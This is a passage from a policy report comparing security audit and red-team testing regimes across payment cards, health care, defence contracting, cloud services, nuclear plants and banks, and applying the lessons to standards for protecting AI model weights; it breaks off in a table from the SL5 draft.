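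Full compliance is also a demanding measure, because an organisation that fails a single requirement does not count. On average, the organisations in the 2023 sample failed only 4.5 percent of the controls. If an organisation kept each of the 252 detailed requirements then in force working 99 percent of the time, and failures were independent, it would meet all of them at once only about 8 percent of the time (0.99^252). So the rate of full compliance can be low even when most organisations keep nearly all their controls working.

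In 2023, fewer than half of the organisations met every part of the requirement to test security regularly, the worst result for any of the 12 main requirements. One in five failed the check for four external scans in the previous 12 months, so requiring quarterly scans does not guarantee that organisations run them. About 15 percent failed the check that they had fixed the weaknesses found in a penetration test and tested again.

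### Breached while compliant

In 2013, attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the breach to insecure practices inside Target's network, and note that the company was marked as PCI DSS compliant. A better quarterly scan by an approved vendor might not have helped, because those scans examine only internet-facing systems. Internal scans, penetration tests and on-site assessors were meant to find weaknesses inside the network.

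After such a breach, people can dispute what the compliant status meant. The assessor may have been wrong, the company may have let its controls lapse afterwards, or the weak systems may have fallen outside the assessor's sample. According to Verizon's 2015 report, quoted in Digital Transactions, a pass establishes only that a company "was able to demonstrate compliance at that moment", for the sites and systems the assessor checked.

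The industry replies that breached companies were not actually compliant when they were attacked. In 2017, Verizon reported that this was true of every organisation whose card data breach it had investigated. These organisations also did worse on 10 of the 12 main requirements, which is some evidence that the controls help. But investigators who know a break-in happened have more reason to search thoroughly than a yearly assessor does, so they would probably find more faults even in equally well-run companies.

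Most organisations fall short of full compliance much of the time. In 2016, the best year in Verizon's series, nearly 45 percent failed the interim assessment, and in 2023 almost 86 percent did. An investigator with hundreds of requirements to check after a breach will usually find one that the company had not met, which is enough to make the company non-compliant.

Reclassifying breached retailers as non-compliant makes the certificate uninformative for anyone who has to rely on it before an attack. Suppose 1,000 retailers hold valid certificates and attackers breach 20 of them in the following year. A bank could compare that 2 percent with the rate among similar retailers without certificates to learn how much protection a certificate indicates. If the industry reclassifies the 20 as non-compliant, the breach rate among compliant retailers is zero, and it would still be zero if attackers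 had breached 200. The bank cannot use that figure to choose a retailer, because when it has to choose, the 20 hold the same certificate as the other 980.

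## Contractors, hospitals and cloud providers, from self-attestation to outside checks

Most small merchants report on their own security by filling in a questionnaire. For years, American defence contractors that stored military designs on their computers similarly declared that they met the Pentagon's security requirements, and the Pentagon mostly accepted this without checking. Hospitals were in a similar position under the health privacy law HIPAA. When auditors examined samples of contractors and hospitals, they found that many lacked required protections.

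In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US programmes that make companies protect sensitive data or dangerous sites, including both of these cases. They concluded that self-attestation alone is not enough to ensure that organisations meet security requirements.

### RAND's comparison of security programmes

The comparison also includes nuclear plants, companies that hold classified information, and the programmes in this table.

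| Programme | What it protects | Weakness that Mitch and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|
| Electric grid standards | The power supply | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary, before a 2005 law |
| Chemical plant standards | Chemicals that someone could steal or release | The government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Some scanners missed known flaws |
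| HIPAA | Health records | The government had too few investigators, and its audits were too narrow |
| Defence contract rules | Unclassified military information | Contractors' own statements were unreliable |
| FedRAMP | Government data in commercial cloud services | Delays led some agencies to use services without authorisation |

These weaknesses mostly concern compliance. Mitch and colleagues could not find enough public data on how secure the covered organisations actually were, so they drew no firm conclusion about which programme gives the best security. Their evidence shows that organisations often claim to do more than they do, but not how many break-ins an outside audit prevents.

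### What auditors found when they looked

In July 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that a sample of contractors that kept sensitive military information on their own networks had not consistently installed the required controls. Deficiencies included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), poor handling of known vulnerabilities and weak protection of the information. A contractor can easily check whether its staff log in with a password alone, so an outsider didn't need sophisticated methods to find that fault. Mitch and colleagues give no failure rate, so the audit is better evidence that contractors' statements could be wrong than of how often they were.

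The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, also relied mainly on self-assessments at first. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 health-care providers, insurers and similar organisations, plus 41 companies that handle health data for them. Auditors reviewed documents remotely and did not test systems. HIPAA requires each organisation to analyse the risks to its electronic records, but of those checked on this point, only 14 percent in the first group and 17 percent in the second substantially met the requirement. An organisation that has not worked out where its records are or who might want them has little basis for attesting that its controls are adequate.

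Some of these failures probably come from a lack of expertise rather than dishonesty. Smaller health-care providers have reported difficulty completing the risk analysis. Mitch and colleagues note that auditors often act partly as advisers, explaining how a general requirement applies to a particular organisation, and a company that only assesses itself does not get this help.

HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so the 207 audits reached about one in 5,000. In November 2024, the health department's inspector general reported that the audits had examined only eight of 180 requirements. Two of the eight concerned administrative safeguards, and none concerned physical or technical safeguards, such as locks, access controls and encryption. A hospital could therefore have done well in an audit even if every employee could open every patient's file. The inspector general judged the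 audits too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

Broader audits need more people, but the department's investigative staff shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 people at one point. Breaches and complaints rose substantially over the same period.

### HIPAA's present and proposed testing duties

HIPAA's security rule requires a hospital to evaluate its security periodically and when its operations or environment change. The rule does not define how often the periodic evaluations must take place or explicitly require penetration tests, and the hospital can do the evaluations itself.

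In January 2025, the department proposed requiring a vulnerability scan at least every six months, and a penetration test and a compliance audit at least every 12 months. The scans and penetration tests would be as frequent as those under the FTC's Safeguards Rule. Companies that handle data for hospitals would also have to confirm in writing each year that they had installed the required technical safeguards. The proposal has no legal force unless the department issues a final rule.

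Even then, hospitals could use their own qualified staff for much of this work, so the proposal would do more to make testing more frequent than to make testers independent.

### The Pentagon's answer, and its suspension

The Pentagon decided to change who does the testing. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) makes a security assessment a condition of winning certain contracts, and the level of assessment depends on the information a company handles. Level 1 covers ordinary contract information that the government does not intend to publish. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, such as some engineering drawings, which is sensitive enough to need legal protection. Level 3, for the most sensitive work, would add an assessment by the government.

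| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | 15 | 110 |
| Assessment interval | One year | Three years |
| Assessor under the original plan | The company | An outside organisation for most companies |
| Assessor since July 2026 | The company | The company |
| Signed affirmation of compliance | Yearly | Yearly |

*Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains who would need an outside assessor. The requirement applied to contractors whose information fell in the defence category of the government's registry, and to subcontractors that handled such information under the same contract. The Pentagon expected 35 percent of defence companies to need an outside assessment and only 2 percent to qualify for a Level 2 self-assessment.

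The first phase, with self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement a year later. After three years, the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) would have applied CMMC to nearly all contracts involving either kind of information, except purchases of ordinary commercial products.

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase of CMMC. A memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from new and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. Contractors must still meet the same security requirements,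 and the government carries out selected assessments of its own.

### Cost and the shortage of assessors

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason. It cited estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, dropping the outside assessor would save about a third of the cost. Much of the expense probably comes from installing and documenting the controls, which contractors must do either way.

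Contractors' comments support this. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security company Hive Systems, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments. Respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information needs protection. Some also complained about assessment fees. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessment and any necessary repairs. He wanted the government to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would need the full protection.

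The shortage of assessors is harder to dismiss. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said there were around 100 outside assessors and thought the Pentagon needed thousands. The Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. If each company were assessed every three years, 100 assessors would each have to complete about 255 assessments a year, roughly one every working day. In MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says "severe shortages" of assessors were among the problems driving small businesses away from defence work.

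Davies also criticised compliance as "a point in time check". SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that she wants a more dynamic framework. But since the suspension, a Level 2 contractor still undergoes a full assessment only once every three years, and now conducts it itself. The Pentagon is again relying largely on self-assessment, which its inspector general found inadequate in 2019.

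Travis, in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC*, argues that there is "absolutely no substitute" for verification by outsiders. He runs the body that accredits CMMC assessors, so he has an interest in requiring outside verification, although the 2019 audit supports his complaint about self-assessment. For now, the Pentagon is moving away from outside verification. The review asked companies how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

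In October 2026, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options Hive Systems described include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security standards and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The Pentagon had not adopted any of them at that point.

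Many contractors have carried on despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a company that sells these assessments, in which 78.2 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had an outside Level 2 certificate. Pressure from large contractors may be one reason, since only 10.6 percent of subcontractors said the companies they supply had paused the requirement. Redspin's respondents may be more interested in certification than the average contractor, so the share among all contractors could be lower.

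### What can go wrong within three years

A Level 2 assessment is valid for three years, whoever carries it out, as long as the company affirms its compliance every year. Companies with less sensitive information reassess themselves more often, once a year.

As with the card standard, small chances of failure add up across many requirements, and here they also add up over time. If each of the 110 requirements has an independent 1 percent chance per year of lapsing and nobody checks again, a company that met them all at the start has a 33 percent chance of still meeting them all after one year and a 4 percent chance after three. Many lapses would be minor, but one could be in the control that keeps an attacker away from the designs.

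Under the 110 requirements, companies must assess their controls periodically, monitor them continuously and scan for vulnerabilities. The requirements set no interval for the assessments or scans and do not include a penetration test. How long a fault lasts therefore depends mostly on the testing each company designs for itself.

The Pentagon also lets a Level 2 company hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it fixes certain unmet requirements. This is sensible when the gap is a missing document, but an attacker could exploit a gap in the company's defenses during that time.

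According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Department of Justice alleged that ILC Dover and a related aerospace company used an outside cloud service for sensitive defence documents from February 2023 to October 2024 without making sure it met the required standard. An assessor who examined the companies in January 2023 and again three years later would have missed the entire period.

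The government also alleged that the companies had submitted inaccurate assessments and, for long stretches between 2018 and 2024, lacked the required security plans. The companies agreed to pay $13 million under the False Claims Act, which prohibits false claims for government money. The allegations did not identify a data breach. The risk of such a payment gives executives good reason to check before signing the yearly affirmation, but they can still sign in good faith when an untested control is broken.

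### NIST's controls for testing controls

Rules for government computer systems treat testing as a control in its own right. NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes three that correspond to different kinds of check:

- **CA-2, control assessments.** The organisation plans an assessment, chooses assessors, checks whether its controls work as intended and reports the results.
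- **CA-7, continuous monitoring.** The organisation decides what to measure and how often, analyses the results and responds to them.
- **CA-8, penetration testing.** The organisation has testers attack the systems it selects.

NIST lets each organisation set its own intervals, so an agency could adopt CA-2 (control assessments) with a three-year interval and still follow the catalogue. NIST's standard sets of controls include CA-2 and CA-7 (continuous monitoring) for every federal system, but CA-8 (penetration testing) only for systems where a breach would cause severe harm. These sets also require independent assessors for all but the least sensitive systems.

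### How FedRAMP fills in the blanks

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies these controls to cloud services that federal agencies use, and it sets intervals. In its traditional form, it works as follows:

1. The provider and a sponsoring agency classify the service as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a breach would cause.
2. An accredited outside assessor tests the controls and tries to break in.
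3. The agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can reuse the assessment.
4. The provider scans its systems every month and reports the open flaws. It normally has 30 days to fix serious ones, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for minor ones.
5. An outside assessor returns every year to run a new penetration test and examine some of the controls.

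A provider also needs approval or further assessment for significant changes. If it repeatedly misses deadlines, the authorities can demand a corrective plan, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

This combines a check before use with repeated tests afterwards, but some controls are tested more often than others. The assessor examines a core set every year and rotates through the rest within three years. A fault that a scan can detect goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, while a fault in a control that the assessor examines only once every three years could last 18 months on average if nothing else exposes it.

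FedRAMP's levels are also based on how much damage a breach would do, whereas RAND's Security Levels are based on which attackers a system can stop. A high-impact service therefore needs stronger controls, but its FedRAMP authorisation does not establish which attackers it can stop.

FedRAMP's thorough initial review has been slow. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme struggled to handle the growing number of providers, and that some agencies used unauthorised services to avoid the delay. A demanding check can therefore leave data less safe if people bypass it.

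### FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced 20x, a redesign meant to speed up authorisation. It began with a pilot for low-impact services, then moved to moderate-impact ones. In the traditional process, applicants write hundreds of pages describing their controls. Under 20x, a provider shows that it meets a shorter list of security goals, where possible with evidence that software collects directly from its systems.

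A provider could write a script that lists every staff account each day and reports any that lacks multifactor authentication. An assessor would check that the script covers all accounts. A fault that the script can detect would go undetected for about half a day on average, compared with six months under a yearly examination. The provider would also have less reason to tidy up just before the assessor arrives.

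Critics of automated evidence object that it measures whatever is easy to measure. A script can confirm that an egress limit is in place, but not that the limit is the right one. It can list the engineers with access to the weights, but cannot easily show whether all of them need it or whether one of them would sell a copy. Providers may also focus their effort on the measured items. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid standards may just tick the boxes and assume they are secure, and automation could make this easier to do.

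The objection also applies to manual audits, since an auditor who collects screenshots and signed policies is measuring what is easy to collect, and does so only once a year. The value of automated checks depends largely on whether they replace harder tests or free up time for them.

In the earlier calculations, the access rule was broken 21 percent of the time with a yearly full test alone. Adding frequent scans that recognised half the kinds of fault cut this to 12 percent, but with the same scans and a full test only every three years, it was 30 percent. A provider that automates its checks and then cuts back its full tests could therefore end up worse off than one with no automation.

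CMMC's reviewers face a similar choice. MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* quotes experts, many from companies that sell security products, who disagree over whether the Pentagon should keep certification or put more weight on security outcomes. Outcomes are closer to what the Pentagon wants to know, but they are hard to measure. Serious breaches are rare at any one company, and a contractor with poor monitoring may report none because it missed them.

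### AI developers and government authorisations

Federal agencies already use advanced AI models through authorised cloud services. By mid-2025, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models, and Amazon offered Anthropic's, in government clouds authorised at FedRAMP's high level. Those authorisations apply to the cloud companies' services, so, like SOC 2 reports, they may not cover the copies of the weights that developers use for training and research. A developer's authorisation for its own product could have the same gap.

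Developers also use NIST's catalogue when no authorisation requires it. Mitch and colleagues found that the security policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on Special Publication 800-53, among other standards. A developer that follows the catalogue voluntarily can choose its own intervals for CA-2, CA-7 and CA-8, and no agency will suspend it for missing them.

CMMC would rarely apply to model weights even if the Pentagon restored outside assessments, because it protects information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf. Weights that a developer trains for its own commercial products are normally not covered.

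## Simulated attacks on nuclear plants, banks and a federal agency

An agency can't tell from a FedRAMP authorisation which attackers a cloud service could stop. Some regulators test this more directly by having a skilled team simulate an attack. The method matters for model weights because the strongest attackers on RAND's scale are states, and a developer needs to know whether its defences work before a state attacks. US nuclear plants, European banks and at least one US federal agency have gone through such tests.

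### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, has run force-on-force inspections since 1991. A mock attack team tries to reach and pretend to destroy the equipment that prevents a radiation release, and the plant's guards try to stop the team. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, each plant was inspected this way about once every eight years, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. A 2005 law required an inspection at least every three years.

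The mock attackers imitate the "design basis threat", an official description of the adversary a plant must be able to defeat. The public version in the eCFR includes violent assault, stealth and deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that since 2007 the design basis threat has also included several teams attacking from different entry points.

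This threat excludes attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that a 1967 rule deals with those attacks separately, and plants do not have to defend against them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC has also never required defences against attack by jets or drones. The Union is an advocacy group that has criticised the NRC for years.

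An inspection of the traditional kind works as follows, according to the NRC:

1. Inspectors spend a week at the plant, where they study its defence plan and rehearse possible attacks on a model of the site. With advice from active-duty special operations troops, they write scenarios aimed at likely weaknesses.
2. The attack team turns the scenarios into a detailed plan. The inspectors approve it and give it to the plant, which works out how to run the exercise safely.
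3. The attack team rehearses for two weeks (three from 2027). Meanwhile, the plant can object that a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the defined threat.
4. The inspectors return for the exercise. One set of guards protects the plant for real, while another fights the mock attackers with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment.
5. The inspectors judge the result and check that the plant has recorded any weaknesses for repair.

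The result depends on a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain coolant from the spent fuel. The table gives the 2025 results from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
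| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers notionally destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers notionally destroyed all of it | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something unusual, such as a failure to control the exercise, made the result unreliable | 0 |

These 33 exercises took place at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility. Three more were canceled because of bad weather and a government shutdown.

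After a failure, the plant adds temporary protection where necessary and works on a lasting repair. The NRC can order a plant to shut down over serious security problems, but it rated all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 as of "very low" security significance. Under that rating, the NRC takes no further action once the plant has corrected the problem. This seems lenient for an exercise in which attackers notionally destroyed everything they needed to damage the core. NRC staff argue that pauses and simulations can distort an exercise. That may justify caution about a single result, but it doesn't show that the weakness was minor.

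Plants used to fail much more often. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 of them (47 percent) had failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. Lyman, who gives these figures, agrees that security has improved significantly since then. But the threat, the attack team and the rules have all changed, so the drop from 47 percent to 6 percent (two of 33 exercises) isn't a clean measure of the improvement. Lyman also writes that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC's figures are roughly consistent with this on average, though it recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024.

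After two decades of these inspections, NRC staff reported that exercises still revealed weaknesses they could not readily see in security plans and other documents. This is good evidence for repeated realistic tests, especially because the staff were recommending cuts to the inspection programme at the time.

### Do the rules favour the defenders?

A real attack would come as a surprise, but Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House subcommittee that plants learned of the exercises 8 to 12 weeks ahead. She added that, according to the GAO, guards could tell to within minutes when the simulated attack would begin.

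The NRC replies that it gives notice for safety and because the plant has to arrange two sets of guards. Both reasons are sound, and in a surprise exercise guards with live ammunition could shoot at the mock attackers. But notice limits what can be concluded from a pass. A plant that passes after weeks of preparation might still do badly when its guards aren't expecting an attack, though one that fails would probably also fail on an ordinary night.

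Critics can also question the attack teams' independence, because the nuclear industry's trade association runs one of the two teams that the NRC uses, and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, run the other. The NRC sets training standards for the teams, and its inspectors and the military advisers supervise the teams.

Plants, by contrast, complain that some scenarios are unfair to the guards. In response, the NRC plans to use other inspections instead of exercises to assess certain tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow unattended openings. It also plans to limit how many of the defined threat's capabilities a single scenario can combine, tentatively from January 2027 (Bream, 2026, *Security Baseline Inspection Program Changes*). In 2003, the GAO recommended that exercises use the attackers' full capabilities, and it later recorded that the NRC had done so. The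 new limit may make scenarios more plausible, but the exercises will then provide less evidence of how plants would handle the full threat.

### The move to exercises run by the plants

In February 2026, NRC staff proposed a cheaper programme that kept two exercises per inspection, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). The staff also wanted to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, because the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios.

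The commissioners accepted the second idea but not the first. Under their decision, set out in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the NRC leads one exercise at each plant in every three-year cycle and inspects another that the plant runs itself. Since July 2026, plants have been able to write the scenario for the NRC-led exercise, using conditions that the NRC sets and subject to its approval. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe a single exercise run by the plant.

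NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents the changes as a way to keep the goals of security inspections while using about half the resources. Lyman told Reuters that the result would be a "dog-and-pony show" (Gardner, 2026). The NRC replied that shifting from pass/fail results to training would significantly reduce concerns about conflicts of interest.

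The NRC's reply has some merit, because a plant has less reason to make an exercise easy if nobody scores it. But US law requires the NRC to evaluate plants' security and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises. Its staff list three main protections against such conflicts: an independent attack team, standard equipment and scenarios written by the NRC. They say none of these applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. The staff must tell the commissioners by June 2028 how the new system will work, and Bream says the plan will include controls to satisfy the law.

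The commissioners also told staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines significantly. Without scored exercises, the staff will have less evidence of such a decline.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo a similar test of their computer systems, normally every three years. DORA's term for this is threat-led penetration testing, which this report calls a red-team exercise.

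Authorities select firms according to how much damage their failure would do to the financial system and how exposed their technology is. Detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 point to systemically important banks, large payment companies, clearing houses and leading trading venues, among others. The test then has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The bank appoints a small control team, which keeps the test secret from other staff. The team proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the scope.
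2. **Threat intelligence.** An outside company studies who might attack this particular bank and how. The control team chooses at least three scenarios.
3. **Attack.** Testers attack for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can help them past an obstacle so that they can also test the defences behind it.
4. **Closure.** The control team tells the defenders about the test. Both sides write reports and replay the attack together, and the bank sends the authority a summary and a plan for repairs.

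The testers work on live systems because a copy may lack the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that an attacker would exploit. This puts real services at risk, so the control team has to manage the danger and can suspend the test.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank followed the rules for the test, which lets authorities in other EU countries recognise the result. A bank can receive this attestation even if the testers reached all their targets.

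DORA requires testers to have suitable expertise, a good reputation and professional insurance. Under the detailed rules, an outside team needs a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two other members with two years each. The large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. Threat intelligence must always come from outside the firm.

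These rules avoid some of the problems with card-industry scans. The bank still pays its testers, but it does not need a clean result to keep its licence, so it has less reason to look for lenient ones. But the bank's own control team helps set the scope and selects the scenarios, and the authority has to notice if that team leaves out the most worrying ones.

### Weaknesses that recur in CBEST tests

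British regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England publishes summaries of the findings without naming the firms. Its recent summaries describe many of the same basic weaknesses:

- weak passwords and poorly protected login details
- staff and accounts with more access than they need
- systems that firms have not patched or have configured badly
- too few barriers between parts of a network
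- monitoring that misses attackers or responds slowly
- staff whom attackers can trick into helping them

Few of these weaknesses require a state's resources to exploit, and cheaper checks could find many of them. A firm that fixes those before a CBEST test lets the testers concentrate on problems that only a skilled attacker would find.

The regulators test different firms from year to year, so the recurring list does not show that individual firms ignore their results. To learn whether CBEST leads to lasting repairs, a researcher would need to compare successive tests of the same firm.

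### Five months inside a federal agency

In July 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory about SILENTSHIELD, its programme of long, unannounced tests that imitate hostile states. In early 2023, a CISA team had begun testing an unnamed civilian federal agency. The agency's defenders did not detect the team during roughly the first five months. After this covert phase, the team worked openly with the defenders to improve their detection and response.

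CISA traced much of the failure to how the agency organised its defence. Staff did not collect, keep and analyse activity logs effectively. Responsibility was spread across separate teams, and slow coordination procedures hindered investigators. The defenders also relied too much on recognising known signs of attack, which helps little against a capable adversary that changes its methods.

Early in the test, CISA told a few trusted officials at the agency about an unpatched system. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not examine the affected machines thoroughly enough to discover that someone had already broken in. A vulnerability scan could have found the missing patch but would not have revealed how the agency handled the warning.

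This case shows that an organisation can have security staff, tools and procedures and still fail to notice a skilled team for five months. Because it involved only one agency, it can't be used to estimate how long intruders go unnoticed across the government.

### The three programmes compared

| | Nuclear plants | EU banks under DORA | SILENTSHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker imitated | An armed group within the official threat | Adversaries likely to target that bank | A hostile state's hackers |
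| Notice | The plant knows weeks ahead | Only a small control team knows | Only a few trusted officials know |
| Interval | Three years | Normally three years | None fixed |
| Published cost | Inspectors' time only: at least 37 to 60 hours per plant per year, down from 92 | None in the regulation | None in the advisory |
| What a pass means | Until mid-2026, that guards protected the target set in that exercise; no pass or fail since | No pass; an attestation confirms that the bank followed the rules | No pass; CISA reports weaknesses |

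King and Bream's nuclear figures leave out the cost of guards, attack teams and the plant's own preparation, so they greatly understate the total.

None of the three programmes now gives a pass or fail. This encourages organisations to be open about weaknesses, but outsiders such as customers or lawmakers have to interpret the results themselves, often without seeing the full report.

### How to read a failed attack

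Suppose a bank's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and a test team fails to break in. Call the team's chance of success *a* against strong defences and *b* against weak ones. The chance that the defences are strong is now:

P(strong | failed attack) = (1 − a) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)]

A skilled team might succeed 10 percent of the time against strong defences and 60 percent against weak ones. If it fails, the chance that the defences are strong rises from 50 to 69 percent. A poor team might succeed 1 percent of the time against strong defences and 10 percent against weak ones. If it fails, the chance rises only to 52 percent, so the bank learns almost nothing, even though both teams might write "we did not gain access".

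Repetition helps if the attempts are independent. A second failure would raise the figure from 69 to 84 percent if both teams were skilled, but only from 52 to 55 percent if both were poor. NRC staff wanted two exercises per inspection for a similar reason.

The team's time matters as much as its skill. DORA's minimum of three testers for 12 weeks comes to 36 person-weeks. An SL4 attacker on RAND's scale can use 100 specialists for a year, which is about 5,200 person-weeks, or more than 140 times as much. Real test teams may be larger, and they get help that an attacker would not, but neither comes close to making up the difference. In the SILENTSHIELD test, CISA's team reached only part of the agency's network through its first way in and needed a second to reach the rest. A team with time for just one attempt might have reported that most of the network was secure.

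The result also depends on the team's starting point. Testers who start outside the network and fail learn little about what a dishonest employee could do, so it is much more reassuring if they fail even with an employee's account. Testers who must avoid certain systems or suppliers also cannot show that those routes are safe.

A useful report states which attacker the team imitated, how many people worked for how long, what access and help they had, and what they were forbidden to do. It should also record how far they got, when the defenders noticed, and whether the defenders stopped the team or it ran out of time, because stopping a team early is some evidence that the defenders' monitoring works.

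### Why three years is a long interval

With a test every three years, a fault that only a simulated attack can find goes undetected for 18 months on average. Nuclear plants run their own exercises in the years between NRC inspections. The walls, fences and distances that their guards rely on change slowly, but a company's computer network can change substantially within months.

The NRC also now inspects plants' computer security every three years instead of every two. These inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025. Staff argued that plants now comply better and that many findings were to be expected while the requirements were relatively new. But they acknowledged that the change could delay the discovery of faults that plants do not find themselves, just as plants are installing more digital equipment. The average delay for such faults rises from 12 months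 to 18.

Testing a whole organisation for months every quarter would be impractical and would leave the defenders little time for repairs between tests. DORA partly addresses this by requiring firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least yearly by other means, and authorities can change a firm's three-year interval between long exercises. A firm can further shorten the gap between tests by rerunning the attacks that succeeded last time after each repair or major system change, and using the long exercise mainly to look for new ones. A developer that red-teams its weight store could do the same.

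## Standards for protecting model weights and how to test them

Before a red team can test a weight store, someone has to decide which defences it should have. RAND's 2024 report listed measures for each of its Security Levels (SLs), as guidance for security teams rather than a compliance regime. Two documents from 2026 are closer to formal standards. RAND wrote one for SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and a separate task force drafted one for SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states.

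### RAND's SL3 controls

RAND's 2024 benchmarks already gave testing a large role. SL2 requires outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws. SL3 adds red-team exercises by an elite outside team and ongoing penetration tests, including attempts to get into the buildings. The developer has to fund the red team well, show it the designs and code, and let it test what an insider could do.

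However, the overviews of these levels use words like "ongoing" and "frequent" instead of numbers. For example, SL3 calls for frequent searches for signs of a past break-in, so an auditor could not say whether two a year are enough. RAND warned that judging which real systems meet a given level is difficult and even controversial.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for this level, adapted from NIST's Special Publication 800-53. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

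An auditor can check numbered controls one at a time, and a developer that already follows NIST's catalogue can see what it still lacks. But NIST leaves test intervals to each organisation, so a developer that adapts NIST's controls needs to set an interval for every test and decide what happens when one fails. More general guidance leaves similar choices open. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* has providers define their own requirements for testing, validation and monitoring.

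Testing should also start before the last control is in place. Suppose each of the 262 controls has a 5 percent chance per year of lapsing, and a developer installs them evenly over 12 months without testing any. About six or seven will have lapsed by the time it finishes.

### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it is also preparing a roadmap for reaching SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. Their draft therefore starts with what takes years to arrange, mainly buildings, chips and staff vetting.

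The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that run only approved software. Each enclave must fit inside one site and belongs to a larger research network with no internet connection. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. The buildings follow US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and double doors that admit one person at a time.

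A reviewer has to check most of this before anyone builds it, but the draft also sets intervals for some later checks and lets the developer choose the others.

| What the developer checks | Interval in the draft |
|---|---|
| How sensitive each job is | Yearly, and after significant changes in duties or access |
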